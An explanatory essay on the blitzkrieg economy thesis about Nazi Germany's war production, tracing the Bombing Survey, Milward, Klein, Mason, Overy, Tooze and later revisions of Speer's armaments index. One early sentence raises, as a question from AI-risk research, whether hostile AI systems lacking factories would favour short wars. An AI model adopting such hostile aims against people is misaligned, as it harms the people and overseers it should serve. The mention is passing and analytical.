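# The blitzkrieg economy thesis and the short-war strategies of industrially weaker attackers

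## What did the blitzkrieg economy thesis claim?

The blitzkrieg economy thesis holds that Nazi Germany deliberately limited war production until early 1942 to what a series of short campaigns needed, sparing the civilian economy a heavier burden. Economists on the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the effects of Allied bombing in 1945, developed the core idea, and the British historian Alan Milward wrote its best-known version, *The German Economy at War* (1965). Most historians accepted the thesis for at least two decades after the war. Later research on German spending, investment and output overturned most of it, though historians still disagree about how much of a gamble the war was.

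The dispute matters beyond German history. An attacker with fewer factories than the countries it provokes has good reason to end the war before those countries convert their factories to war production. Japan was in this position in 1941, and people who study AI risk have asked whether hostile AI systems with no factories of their own would be too.

In Milward's account, which Lynch and Guirao (2011) summarise in *The implicit theory of historical change in the work of Alan S. Milward*, Germany prepared its economy for one campaign at a time. Before each attack the government raised output in the branches of industry that the campaign would draw on. The armed forces then struck by surprise, with more men and better weapons than the enemy had ready at that moment, and won before the outcome could depend on which side produced more. Because each campaign had its own requirements, the level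 of mobilisation (the shift of workers, factories, materials and income from civilian to military use) could rise or fall. German households kept a standard of living high enough to preserve support for the regime, which would impose a full war economy only if events forced it to.

Milward wrote that no nation had ever spent so much in peacetime on preparing for war, and Lynch and Guirao call the later summary of his view as "a peacetime economy at war" a distortion. Milward argued that Germany had prepared heavily for one kind of war but not for another.

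### Potential, stocks and flows

War potential is what a country could put into the field if it had time. Forces in being are the soldiers and weapons it has now. Harrison (1998), an economic historian of the war, traces potential mainly to a country's size (its population, territory and annual output, or GDP) and its level of development, and to a lesser extent to rearmament before the war. Development matters because poor farming countries tend to break down when they mobilise. Their factories switch to weapons and make little that peasants want to buy, so the peasants stop selling food and the cities go hungry.

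A country's armed forces can be much smaller than its economy could support. In 1941 the United States had more than twice Germany's GDP, but it had 1.6 million people in uniform against Germany's 7.3 million, according to Harrison (1998), *The economics of World War II*. By 1944 it had 11.4 million. A short-war strategy aims to decide the war before the enemy can turn its greater resources into armed forces. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) describes the aim of Germany's early campaigns in these terms.

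Weapons have to be counted both as a stock and as a flow. Suppose an army starts with 3,000 tanks, receives 100 new ones a month and loses 400 a month in battle. It shrinks by 300 a month and has none left after ten months. An army that starts with 1,000 tanks but receives 500 a month grows under the same losses, and after ten months it has 2,000. The first army is far stronger at the start but needs to win early. The second has industrial depth, the ability to keep replacing and enlarging its forces from its own factories, energy, materials and labour. Germany entered the war with a good stock. Using estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the American War Production Board, Harrison finds that Germany made as many munitions from 1935 to 1939 as all its future enemies combined.

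Much of the disagreement over the thesis comes from confusing military spending with weapons production. The military burden is military spending as a share of national income. Munitions output is the quantity of weapons and ammunition that factories deliver. The two can change at different rates, because military spending also covers soldiers' pay and food and the construction of barracks, airfields and new arms plants that will deliver nothing for a year or more. For example, Germany's burden rose from 40 per cent of national income in 1940 to 52 per cent in 1941, while Goldsmith estimated that its munitions output stayed level. Historians can therefore form opposite impressions of the same year, depending on which measure they use.

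A rearming government also has to choose what to build first. Armament in breadth (Milward's "armaments in width") means equipping many units quickly from existing factories, with small reserves behind them. Armament in depth means building the steelworks, fuel plants, ammunition factories and stockpiles that a long war will consume. The two compete for materials, since a tonne of steel can become part of a gun this year or part of a factory that turns out many guns three years later. A country that intends to attack can choose the date and run its reserves down to meet it, while a defender does not know when war will come. Harrison argued in a 1988 article that in the 1930s Germany bought particular weapons and combat stocks for immediate campaigns, while its opponents, unable to choose the time or place of battle, combined current production with a general industrial build-up. Later historians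 attacked the thesis partly by disputing this account of German rearmament.

### The memory of 1918

Britain's navy blockaded Germany throughout the First World War. By 1918 malnutrition was spreading, industrial workers were striking in large numbers, and revolution broke out. The German public held the blockade largely responsible. Harrison and Voth (2025) write in *War of attrition* that the events of that year cast a "long shadow" over the country's later leaders, who fully expected another blockade. The Nazi government tried to make Germany self-sufficient in iron ore, oil and rubber. It never achieved self-sufficiency in food. Its answer was to "feed the war by war" by conquering the lands to the east and taking their food for Germans, with genocidal intent towards the people who lived there.

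According to the blitzkrieg economy thesis, Hitler concluded from the defeat of 1918 that Germany must never again fight a long war. The historian Richard Overy argues in *The Nazi Economy* that Hitler instead concluded that Germany had prepared badly for a long war and should prepare properly for the next. A strong fear of blockade could have led to either conclusion, so it cannot show on its own which one Hitler drew.

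### From rearmament to total war

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor; large-scale rearmament follows |
| 1936 | The Four-Year Plan begins, under Hermann Göring, and steers investment into war industry and synthetic substitutes for imports, above all oil |
| March 1938 | Germany annexes Austria |
| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland; Britain and France declare war |
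| April to June 1940 | Germany conquers Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France |
| 22 June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks the United States; Germany declares war on the United States |
| 10 January 1942 | Hitler issues the "Armament 1942" order |
| 8 February 1942 | Fritz Todt, the armaments minister, dies in an air crash; Albert Speer succeeds him |
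| February 1943 | The German army at Stalingrad surrenders |
| June and July 1944 | Hitler orders industry to concentrate on mass production of existing weapon types and puts Joseph Goebbels in charge of mobilisation for total war |

Milward dated the end of the blitzkrieg economy to the order of 10 January 1942. By then the first campaign in Russia had failed to destroy the Soviet Union in one blow, and Germany had to commit itself to a long war. Speer was appointed four weeks later and took much of the credit for the change after the war, but in Milward's view Todt had already persuaded Hitler to make it. Milward thought that between 1942 and the summer of 1944 Germany still hoped to offset its enemies' numbers with better weapons, and gave up that hope only when it turned to mass production at the expense of quality and living standards.

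### Weaker than whom?

Calling Germany industrially weaker makes sense only in comparison with the coalition against it, which changed every year. In 1939 no single European enemy had a larger economy. Germany's GDP was slightly above the Soviet Union's, well above Britain's and nearly twice France's. The table uses Harrison's estimates, in billions of international dollars at 1990 prices (a unit that removes differences between national price levels). It counts home territories only and includes Austria with Germany. The sums and ratios are calculated from his figures for each country.

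| Year | Enemies | Enemies' GDP | Germany's GDP | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | Britain, France | 486 | 411 | 1.2 |
| 1940, after the fall of France | Britain | 316 | 414 | 0.8 |
| 1941, after the invasion of the Soviet Union | Britain, Soviet Union | 703 | 441 | 1.6 |
| 1942 | Britain, Soviet Union, United States | 1,862 | 444 | 4.2 |

The figure for 1942 uses Harrison's corrected estimate of Soviet GDP, which a spreadsheet error had inflated in the printed book.

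The table counts only home territories, so it leaves out the British and French empires. With their dominions and colonies, the two countries had about 2.4 times the GDP of Germany and Austria in 1938, though much of that income belonged to poor regions from which a government could extract little for war. The table also leaves out Germany's allies and conquests. Harrison estimates that the occupiers took 30 to 40 per cent of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and far smaller shares from the farming lands of eastern Europe. Counting Italy, Japan and occupied France on Germany's side lowers the 1942 ratio from 4.2 to about 2.1. This overstates Germany's strength, since Japan fought a largely separate war and the Axis powers hardly pooled their resources. By 1942 Germany faced roughly two to four times its own economic weight.

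Most of the change came from the United States, which accounted for two-thirds of the enemy total in 1942. Without it, the ratio that year would have been 1.4. In Harrison's reading, German and Japanese leaders also expected to capture rich territories intact and did not expect their enemies' own economies to respond vigorously. On those assumptions, quick victories would have closed the gap. But output fell in the territories they conquered, and American GDP nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944.

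GDP includes bread and haircuts as well as steel. It sets an upper limit on what a country can devote to war, but it does not show how close the country comes to that limit. In the first years of the war, the limit mattered less than surprise, speed and the fighting quality of the German and Japanese forces, but it mattered a great deal once the war became one of attrition.

### Three claims in one thesis

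The thesis joins together three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

**Germany planned short wars.** This claim is about intentions, and the evidence for it is in war plans, directives and what Hitler told his generals. It implies little about the economy, because a government may hope for a quick victory and still run its arms factories at full capacity in case the war lasts longer.

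**The thesis claimed that Germany held its economy back on purpose.** Low weapons output is not enough to establish this, because output can be low for reasons nobody chose. Overy accepts that German factories delivered few weapons for their resources, but in a chapter for Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), he blames poor coordination and armed forces that insisted on high specifications and constant design changes. The historian Adam Tooze has pointed instead to shortages of materials. If the restraint was deliberate, there should be other evidence of it, such as modest military spending, steady household consumption and investment that still served civilian needs.

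**The thesis held that Germany limited its economic mobilization because it could not sustain a long war, or because its leaders feared unrest at home.** The first explanation rests on Germany's lack of raw materials and manpower. The second, which the historian Tim Mason developed in the 1960s, rests on Hitler's fear that lowering workers' living standards would bring back the crisis of 1918.

Germany's material weakness supports only part of the thesis. If Germany was bound to lose a long war, it had a reason to strike early and win fast, but not to make fewer weapons. A government relying on one campaign would want as many tanks as possible on the first day. To explain why Germany would limit arms production, a defender of the thesis must also assume either that the government thought its hold on the home front too fragile to demand more, or that it judged its enemies so unready that a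 modest force would do. If neither was true, Germany may still have gambled on short wars, but with an economy straining to supply them.

Germany could also have planned for a long war in the mid-1940s and found itself at war in 1939 with its programmes half finished. Its output would then have looked much like that of a country that had prepared only for short campaigns.

The blitzkrieg economy thesis is separate from blitzkrieg as a way of fighting, which means fast campaigns by concentrated mobile forces with air support. Overy notes that the German armed forces did not use the word for their own methods. An army can fight this way with any kind of economy behind it. In the summer of 1944 the Soviet and American armies made some of the war's fastest armoured advances, while their governments were spending about 53 and 45 per cent of national income, respectively, on the war. A fast victory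 also does not show what the victor's factories were producing. Germany's defeat of France in six weeks is good evidence about the two armies and their commanders, but hardly any about how Germany had divided its steel between tanks and other uses.

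## Who put the thesis forward, and on what evidence?

During the war, Germany's enemies believed roughly the opposite of the blitzkrieg economy thesis. They thought the Nazi government had spent the 1930s converting the country to war production and that its factories were working at full capacity by 1939. Hitler encouraged this belief, telling the Reichstag on 1 September 1939 that he had spent 90 billion marks on rearmament. Milward (1966) calls that figure completely false in *Die deutsche Kriegswirtschaft 1939-1945*, the German edition of his book. In June 1942 Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare still compared the German economy to an army late in a battle, with all its reserves committed. The ministry believed German arms production had peaked the year before.

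German arms production then tripled. A country that had already committed everything could hardly have managed this, least of all under heavy bombing. Germany had either found new resources after 1941, been using its resources badly, or chosen to hold back. The economists who studied the question in 1945 leaned towards the view that it had held back.

### The Bombing Survey

The American Secretary of War set up the Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944. Its teams followed the advancing armies, searched for records and questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders. Its economists included J. K. Galbraith, Nicholas Kaldor and Burton Klein. Because their task was to measure the effects of bombing, they concentrated on the later years of the war. Milward complained that they neglected much of the early period, which the thesis is about.

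The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) put German arms production in 1940 and 1941 generally below Britain's. It also found signs of slack, such as many factories working a single shift, few women having entered industry and civilian consumption remaining high. It concluded that German industry was "incompletely mobilized" until the defeat outside Moscow in the winter of 1941-42, because German leaders had not expected to need fuller mobilization.

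According to the Survey, Hitler relied on timing. Germany had fewer divisions, fewer raw materials and less basic industry than its potential enemies combined, so he meant to have highly trained forces ready to march while those enemies were still preparing, and to defeat them one at a time. Under this plan, the air force's main job was to support the army, since a campaign that overran a country in weeks would end before the enemy's factories could make any difference. By September 1941 Hitler was so sure he had beaten the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production.

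This account rested on production statistics and interrogations, both of which came largely from Albert Speer's armaments ministry. According to Abelshauser (1999), the team worked from the holdings of the Reich Statistical Office, guided by Rolf Wagenführ, who had prepared the figures for Speer's planning office. Speer himself was one of the most forthcoming prisoners, and his achievement as armaments minister would seem greater if he had inherited a bad position. The generals also had a motive to support the account, since a short-war doctrine imposed by Hitler gave them a convenient explanation for their defeat.

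The Survey's findings also support its conclusion less well than they first appear to. It attributed the rise in output after Moscow more to better industrial efficiency than to general mobilisation. If so, part of the earlier shortfall was probably inefficiency. It also found that single shifts and low recruitment of women lasted throughout the war, including the years when Hitler was demanding every tank he could get. Since machines stood idle at night in 1943 despite that demand, idle machines in 1940 are weak evidence that the government wanted few weapons.

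### Kaldor and Klein

Kaldor, a Hungarian-born Cambridge economist, had spent the war working out how far Britain could still expand its effort. *Kaldor's War* (King, 2007) describes his 1941 test, under which Britain would be fully geared to war only when output was at least 15 per cent above its 1938 level and the government was taking at least half of it. At the end of 1940 the government took 37 per cent.

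Nicholas Kaldor went to Germany after the surrender and published "The German War Economy" in 1946. He wrote that Germany had made "no serious attempt to exploit her own war potential fully", except perhaps for a few weeks in August and September 1944. He judged its effort less thorough than Britain's, Russia's, or its own in the First World War. This went further than the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose economists thought that German leaders had called for all-out production early in 1942.

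Harrison's later figures for the military burden fit poorly with Kaldor's verdict. By 1941, when Germany's arms factories were supposedly underused, military spending alone had passed Kaldor's threshold of half of output. The comparison is rough, because Kaldor's British test used a different measure of output and counted all government spending. But his evidence of slack concerned weapons delivered more than money spent.

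Klein extended the argument to the peacetime economy of 1933 to 1938, first in a 1948 article and then in *Germany's Economic Preparations for War* (1959). His evidence was mostly about investment. By his count, more than half of German investment in those years went to things other than military facilities and basic industry. The state spent more each year on government buildings and roads than on mining, transport and steel. Housebuilding had recovered to about its 1929 level by 1937. Klein argued that Germany went to war with a "prosperous civilian economy" and was far less prepared than the Allies had assumed.

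He also found that the Four-Year Plan had fallen short. Its managers more than doubled Germany's capacity to make synthetic oil between 1936 and 1939, but output in 1939 was 45 per cent below target. This is good evidence that Germany was unready, but not that its government was showing restraint, since it had aimed to produce far more.

Milward notes that A. J. P. Taylor soon drew on Klein's book to support the claim that Hitler had not intended to fight a war. If Germany had barely prepared for war, perhaps it had not been planning one. Milward wrote his own book partly to counter that conclusion while keeping much of Klein's evidence.

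### Milward's mechanism

Milward had based his doctoral thesis on the captured files of the armaments ministry and the armed forces' economic office. He agreed with Klein that Germany did not run a full war economy in 1939 or in the first two years of the war, but he denied that its preparations were therefore small. By his rough figures, Germany spent 18.4 billion marks on arms in 1938 out of a national income of 82 billion, or 22 per cent. Britain spent the equivalent of 4 billion out of 58 billion, or 7 per cent.

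In Milward's account, the system started from armament in breadth. He reckoned that Hitler needed only about 2,000 aircraft and 70 divisions to deal with Germany's neighbours, provided that diplomacy kept them from combining. Milward considered synthetic oil and rubber vital, but thought the programme otherwise needed little new industrial capacity.

The government then kept the arms sector at a roughly constant size and changed what it made. Before the attack on France, factories turned out unusually large numbers of vehicles and mobile weapons. The emphasis moved to aircraft and naval equipment for the campaign against Britain, then to general army equipment before the invasion of the Soviet Union. Each increase required cuts in another branch of the arms industry. Milward argued that heavy investment in armament in depth would have hindered these quick shifts by tying up labour and materials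 in projects that took years to finish.

Switching on this scale required someone who could overrule everyone else. Hitler did it by Führer order, a decree that every agency had to put first. Milward thought democratic governments would have found such abrupt changes almost impossible. Germany could make them without detailed statistics or a central planning staff, which suited a state whose ministries, party bosses and armed services ran rival economic empires.

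The arms sector took a limited share of the economy, so consumer industries could largely carry on. Milward gave political reasons for this. The Berlin police chief's files were full of warnings that even small hardships might cause unrest. The Gauleiter, the party's regional chiefs, resisted cuts in consumer goods and tried to keep skilled workers in their own districts. A full war economy would have meant overriding the Gauleiter, through whom Hitler exercised much of his power.

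Conquest supplied what the system did not produce. Germany had plenty of coal but no chromium, nickel or tungsten of its own, and it had used up its reserves of copper and tin by the spring of 1939. Stockpiles might cover a short campaign, and victory could refill them. The Survey's economists had already noted that by 1942 conquest had given Germany foreign workers, the factories of France, the Low Countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and access to nearly all the imported materials it had lacked, apart from oil and rubber. According to Lynch and Guirao in *The Intellectual Legacy of Alan S. Milward*, Milward later calculated that France alone contributed the equivalent of about a quarter of its pre-war national product. He thought Hitler meant to maintain both arms production and civilian consumption by making the occupied countries pay part of the cost.

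All of this depended on fighting enemies who were isolated and weaker, and in Milward's account it ended when the Soviet Union survived the winter of 1941-42. Lynch and Guirao present the date as a central disagreement between Milward and the Americans, who they say placed the turning point a year later, at Stalingrad. That may fit Klein, but the Survey's summary report puts the turning point at the defeat at Moscow, as Milward did. Milward and the Americans disagreed more sharply about Speer. Milward thought they had accepted Speer's version of events uncritically, which led them to underrate what Germany had done before 1942 and overrate the change after it.

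Milward also objected to the Survey's description of the short-war doctrine as a continuing handicap. He pointed out that Germany had conquered most of Europe with it and began to lose only when it had to fight a war of attrition. This is a fair defence of the strategy, but quick victories are not evidence that Germany had a short-war economic policy.

Priority switching, the most distinctive part of Milward's mechanism, can also support the opposite conclusion, that Germany was already short of resources. If the economy had large unused reserves, the government could have built more tanks before the invasion of Russia without taking steel and workers from other weapons. Milward read the constant size of the arms sector as a limit that Hitler chose, but a limit set by materials or labour would have produced the same switching.

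### Mason, Overy and the fear of unrest

Tim Mason, a historian of the German working class, developed the political part of the argument most fully. Rearmament had ended unemployment, and by 1938 employers were competing for scarce workers. Trade unions were illegal, but workers could change jobs for better pay, stay away or slow down. Shifting more of the economy into arms would have meant holding down wages and directing labour by force, and Mason thought the regime repeatedly held back from this because its leaders feared a repeat of 1918. In his best-known example, the government abolished extra pay for overtime, night and Sunday work in September 1939. Workers responded by staying away and working less hard, and within months the government had begun to restore the payments.

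Mason also argued, more ambitiously, that shortages of labour, food and foreign currency had become a crisis that the regime could not solve by peaceful means, and that this helped push Hitler into war in 1939. War offered the prospect of plunder and foreign workers, and a reason to demand sacrifices.

Klein and Mason describe rather different economies, although historians often cite them together and Overy calls their arguments complementary. In Klein's account, Germany had slack and a comfortable civilian sector. The kind of crisis Mason described could only have come from rearmament already heavy enough to strain the labour market and the balance of payments. Mason's evidence therefore fits Milward's view that Germany had armed heavily much better than it fits Klein's.

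Overy answered Mason in *Past and Present* in 1987, and the journal printed Mason's response two years later. Overy accepted that the economy was under strain but denied that this amounted to a crisis. The state controlled wages, prices, trade and investment, and he found no sign that Hitler or his officials thought in the summer of 1939 that they were losing control. Overy argued that Hitler attacked Poland because he judged that Britain and France would not seriously fight for it. Since 1982, Overy had argued that Hitler was preparing for a much larger war later. In Overy's view, war came in 1939, before the economy was ready, because Hitler's foreign policy had run ahead of his economic plans, not because economic trouble at home had driven him to it.

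In his chapter for Broadberry and Harrison, Overy adds that the picture of a brittle dictatorship took hold in the West in the late 1930s and helped to justify the bombing campaign, which was supposed to break public support for the war. That support did not break. The Survey's own researchers found that bombing badly damaged morale but that workers largely kept working. People who kept going to the factory after losing their homes would probably have accepted fewer consumer goods in 1940.

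That is strong evidence that the regime was stable, but Mason's argument about restraint depends on what Hitler feared, and rulers can fear revolts that would never have happened. Milward had already argued that the soundness of the warnings in the Berlin police files did not matter in judging their effect on Hitler. The retreat over overtime pay shows that the government gave way to workers at least once. To show that it also set the size of its arms programme with workers in mind, Mason would have needed evidence that Hitler or his ministers turned down weapons for that reason. His claim about the timing of the war is weaker still, because Hitler had diplomatic reasons to attack when he did.

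### From low output to deliberate restraint

Without the detail, the case for a deliberate policy runs as follows:

1. German arms output was low in 1940 and 1941.
2. Germany had the resources to produce much more.
3. Therefore the government intended to keep output low.

Later historians have disputed both premises. The output index has faults that make the early years look worse than they were, and Tooze argues that Germany lacked the materials to do much better. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A tank factory might have an idle night shift because it has no orders for more tanks. It might also have orders it cannot fill, because the army keeps changing the design, another ministry has taken its skilled workers, or its new assembly hall will not open until next year. Output is the same in each case, but only the first involves a decision to make fewer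 tanks.

Supporters of the thesis therefore needed direct evidence of what the government wanted. Their best evidence is Hitler's order of September 1941 to cut war production, which was certainly deliberate. But Hitler thought he had just beaten the Soviet Union when he gave it, and a government that had been straining for maximum output would also cut back once it believed it had won. The order is good evidence of overconfidence in 1941, but it doesn't help much in establishing what the policy was in 1938.

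Milward also relied on General Georg Thomas, head of the armed forces' economic office, whose memoranda had repeatedly urged Germany to cut consumer goods drastically, build more munitions factories and bring more women into work. Milward took these as protests against a policy Hitler had chosen. Yet Thomas also complained of "a struggle of all against all", in which rival agencies wanted to use up every raw material and keep no reserve. This sounds more like the disorder that Overy blames for low output than a planned ceiling on arms.

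Milward's only records of Hitler's own economic thinking dated from after 1942 and were mostly minutes of Hitler's meetings with Speer. He treated the lack of planning documents from before 1942 as a sign that little planning had taken place. But he also acknowledged that much of the most valuable material was lost in 1945, so there may have been plans whose records did not survive. He conceded in the book that economic sources alone could not settle what kind of war Hitler intended. Thirty years later he wrote that if an answer required knowing Hitler's exact intentions, "the debate will never end".

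Tooze, in *chartbook newsletter 25*, denies that the Nazi regime ever had the combined military, economic and diplomatic plan that Milward described. Scherner (2012), in *‘Armament in depth’ or ‘armament in breadth’?*, reports that most scholars no longer believe Germany had a premeditated blitzkrieg strategy, although they still disagree about how far it had prepared for a longer war.

What a government builds can also be evidence of its intentions. Milward himself records that in 1938 the Four-Year Plan office adopted a new oil programme with a target of 11 million tonnes a year by 1944. That date fits poorly with the idea that the government expected to fight only short wars from stockpiles.

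## Did Germany hold its war economy back before 1942?

Overy's chapter for Broadberry and Harrison collects the main evidence that the Nazi government was not holding its war economy back. The evidence on spending and investment is strong, but the evidence on household consumption is weaker because the available series differ on how far consumption fell.

### What Germany put into the war

Germany spent 19 per cent of its national income on the armed forces in 1938-39, against 3 per cent in 1914. That figure excludes the synthetic oil plants and other industry that the government was building for war. By 1939 two-thirds of industrial investment was going into war-related projects. In May 1939, before the war began, 28 per cent of manufacturing workers were filling orders for the armed forces. Military spending then rose from 17 billion marks in 1938/39 to 38 billion in 1939/40 and 56 billion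 in 1940/41.

The pre-war figures weaken Klein's case more than Milward's, since Milward had put pre-war military spending even higher than Overy does. The figures from September 1939 onward are harder to reconcile with Milward's account. He held that the government kept the arms sector at a roughly constant size and changed only what it made, but military spending more than tripled in two years. Part of that money paid and fed a much larger army, so the arms sector need not have grown as fast. Still, a government trying to spare its economy the burden of war is unlikely to have let that burden grow so quickly.

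By Overy's figures, consumption per head in Germany fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, compared with 13 per cent in Britain. From 1939 the government rationed food and household goods. City families lived largely on bread and potatoes and struggled to buy clothes or shoes.

Other estimates show a milder fall. In a review of Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction*, Gordon (2009) cites the historian Avraham Barkai's series for real consumption per head, which rose from 88 in 1933 to 108 in 1939 (1936 = 100), then fell 7 per cent to 100 in 1942. Abelshauser's series for consumer goods output fell by 14 per cent from 1939 to 1942. Output is an imperfect guide to what civilians received, because consumer industries include factories that make boots for soldiers.

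None of these series shows consumption holding steady through the war. But if Barkai's series is right, Germans consumed about as much in 1942 as in 1936, which is consistent with a weaker version of Milward's view that the regime tried to protect consumers. Overy's series is much harder to reconcile with that view.

The Bombing Survey also cited the small number of women entering industry as evidence of slack, but Overy points out that women already made up 37.3 per cent of the German workforce in 1939, a higher share than Britain or the United States reached at any time in the war. Germany therefore had fewer women left to recruit.

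### What it got out

Despite this effort, German factories delivered few weapons. Aircraft received about 40 per cent of war production resources, yet Overy describes their output as stagnant in 1940 and 1941. *A Re-assessment of the German Armaments Production during World War II* (Salavrakos, 2016) compiles production counts from many histories, and these counts often differ. The table uses two of its sets of counts.

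| Year | Aircraft | Tanks and other armoured vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 10,800 | 2,808 |
| 1941 | 11,800 | 6,008 |
| 1942 | 15,600 | 9,278 |
| 1943 | 25,500 | 19,824 |
| 1944 | 39,800 | 27,340 |

Aircraft output rose by only 9 per cent in 1941. Output of armour more than doubled, but from a very low base. Overy counts 3,298 tanks proper for 1941, none of them heavy. Total arms output also stayed flat because factories were making fewer shells, as the army had built up large stocks by 1940. In Tooze's figures, as Salavrakos reports them, ammunition fell from 36 per cent of arms output in July 1940 to 20 per cent in the summer of 1941.

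The comparison with Britain puzzled the Survey's economists, and later figures are still puzzling. According to another historian whom Salavrakos cites, Germany spent 58 per cent more than Britain on military procurement in 1940 but got less for it. If the government was not holding back, something else must explain where the money and labour went.

### How Speer's statisticians measured output

The belief that German output was flat until Speer arrived and then rose sharply rests largely on a single index. Wagenführ's statisticians in Speer's planning office built it by combining rifles, tanks, shells and submarines into one number. For most goods, they multiplied each month's output by its 1943 price. At the prices Salavrakos lists, a Panzer IV tank cost about 116,000 marks and a standard rifle 56, so in an index of this kind one tank counts for as much as some 2,000 rifles. They measured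 bombers and fighters by weight. They expressed each month's total as a percentage of the average for January and February 1942. By July 1944 the index had reached 322.

Measured growth in arms output depends heavily on the starting month. Suppose a factory makes 120 guns in August, 60 in January, when frost stops the trains, and 100 in March. If it makes 180 a month two years later, output has grown by 50 percent since August, 200 percent since January and 80 percent since March.

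| Month taken as 100 | Guns made that month | Index two years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | 120 | 150 |
| January | 60 | 300 |
| March | 100 | 180 |

A manager who took over in January could truthfully say that he had tripled output without mentioning that, five months earlier, the factory had been making twice as many guns as in January.

Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, write that Speer's office deliberately chose two months of low output as the base for its armaments index, to make its later gains look larger. The index rose by a third, from 97 in February 1942 to 129 in March, within weeks of Speer's appointment and before his main reforms. With March as the base, the figure for July 1944 would have been 250.

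The base months cannot explain the whole effect, however. The monthly average for 1941 on the same index was 98, so early 1942 was low compared with the months that followed but normal by 1941 standards. A more serious fault is that Speer's monthly series began only in 1942, so it leaves out the earlier growth in arms production, which Wagenführ's own later book shows was considerable between 1938 and 1940.

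Budraß and his co-authors identify two further ways the index overstated growth after 1941. It included weapons made in occupied countries, and in occupied Poland production for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. It also included old equipment that workshops had only repaired, which takes far less work than building something new.

Counting weapons made in occupied countries also distorted estimates of output per worker. Wagenführ estimated that arms output tripled between January 1942 and July 1944 while the number of arms workers inside Germany's borders grew by only 30 per cent. On those figures, output per worker more than doubled, and historians credited Speer's reforms with the improvement. But the calculation left out the workers outside those borders who made some of the weapons. Wagenführ conceded that his figure might be too high for this reason.

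Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, rebuilt the series for output and productivity. They found continuous expansion interrupted only in 1941, when domestic arms production and labour productivity both fell, and no structural break (a point at which a series leaves its earlier trend) in 1942. A graph that starts in 1941 therefore makes a recovery look like a sudden acceleration. They suggest that the 1941 falls happened because firms were contracting work out and giving each worker more machinery. Both changes can lower output for a while, since new suppliers have to learn the work and new machines take time to bring into use.

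Scherner and Streb conclude that the armaments miracle was "only a statistical construct" that Speer and his statisticians produced through manipulation. The phrase goes too far if it suggests that the growth was imaginary, because German factories delivered more than three times as many aircraft in 1944 as in 1941. Scherner and Streb's case is much stronger on timing. Nearly half of the rise in the wartime index came after December 1943, almost two years into Speer's term, and much of that later growth came from a crash programme for fighter aircraft that had priority for labour and materials.

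### Factories before guns

Part of the money went into new arms plants. Scherner used newly discovered records of German investment and military expenditure, and found that arms purchases stagnated between 1937 and 1939 while investment in the munitions industries grew considerably. He calls this a "sustainable" rearmament strategy, of the kind a country needs for a longer war. Germany was arming in depth when Milward thought it was arming in breadth.

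A shortage of steel and other materials could also have kept purchases flat without any deliberate strategy, but it does not explain why the government put so much of what it had into new factories. A government that expected to win within a few weeks from stockpiled weapons would have had good reason to buy more weapons instead.

Scherner also corrected the investment figures, because officials at the time had counted a good deal of weapons purchasing as investment. Without those purchases, total German investment was not unusually high by modern definitions, despite the huge expansion of munitions plants. Shares calculated from the old totals, including Klein's, therefore need some caution. Scherner still finds a clear shift of investment towards war from the mid-1930s.

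The building continued after the war began. According to Overy's figures, which Salavrakos reports, investment in the arms industry was 1.3 billion marks in the last four months of 1939, 5.8 billion in 1940 and 7.6 billion in 1941. Tooze puts investment in the aircraft industry alone at 5.2 billion marks between September 1939 and January 1942. Tank makers expanded too. Henschel added 100,000 square metres of capacity at Kassel, and large new works went up at Sankt Valentin in Austria and Plauen in Saxony. Germany paid for these plants in the years when, according to the thesis, it was holding its war economy back, and they produced tanks later. Output in 1943 therefore depended heavily on decisions made before Speer took office.

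Ristuccia and Tooze, in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, measured the same build-up by counting machine tools, the lathes, grinders and milling machines that cut metal parts. They matched official German censuses of machinery with surveys by an American trade magazine. In 1930 the United States had just over a million of these machines and Germany had about 700,000. By 1938 Germany had about 990,000, slightly more than American industry had at the start of 1940. At the end of the war Germany had 47 per cent more machine tools per metalworker than the United States.

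Ristuccia and Tooze show that the machines in this enormous stock were mostly new. A third of the German tools in 1938 were less than eight years old, while only 29 per cent of the American tools at the end of 1939 had been bought in the previous ten years. The American figures come from a sample survey and the German ones from a census with little surviving documentation, but the gap is too large for sampling errors to explain easily. Many of the new German machines were types suited to mass production. The Bombing Survey's economists had noticed the stock, but they thought that German firms had hoarded old general-purpose machines as protection against inflation.

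Germany added well over half a million machine tools between 1938 and 1945. Ristuccia and Tooze observe that for every machine tool it installed, it could have had another artillery piece. By their data, the average tool bought in those years cost about 7,400 marks. Salavrakos lists light anti-tank guns at between 5,700 and 8,000 marks, so the comparison seems about right for small guns.

The number of machines is also relevant to the Survey's best-known sign of slack, the many factories that worked a single shift. Budraß and his co-authors think that labour was probably the tightest bottleneck in German war industry, and that arms firms often lacked the workers for two or three shifts because the army had taken them. Junkers, the largest aircraft firm, lengthened the working week instead, from 53 hours in 1938/39 to 58 in 1940/41.

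### What the occupied countries failed to supply

Tooze attributes low output to this investment combined with shortages of materials. Gordon contrasts this explanation with the older view that Germany had enough resources but mismanaged them. In his summary of Tooze's book, Germany hoped to relieve its shortages by conquest but largely failed. German requisitions and a near-total lack of fuel demoralised French farmers, and the French harvest fell by half between 1938 and 1941. Underfed miners dug less coal, which further reduced the supply of steel, already short. Germany made these problems worse by stripping the conquered countries of railway wagons.

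Britain was far better supplied from abroad than Germany. By the end of 1941 it had received about 5,000 aircraft from the United States, while Germany had received 78 from France and the Netherlands. In 1942 Britain imported more than five times as much oil from the United States as Germany did from Romania. Germany had to make much of its fuel from coal in plants that consumed steel and labour.

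Overy rejects the argument from materials on the grounds that Germany had more aluminium, steel, coal, machine tools and manpower than Britain, and than the Soviet Union after the invasion of 1941. This is a strong answer if Tooze means that Germany had less of everything than its enemies. It is weaker if the question is how much Germany had left for weapons after building factories, making synthetic oil and supplying the army with shells, because Germany could have more steel than its rivals and still run short if it was trying to do more with it.

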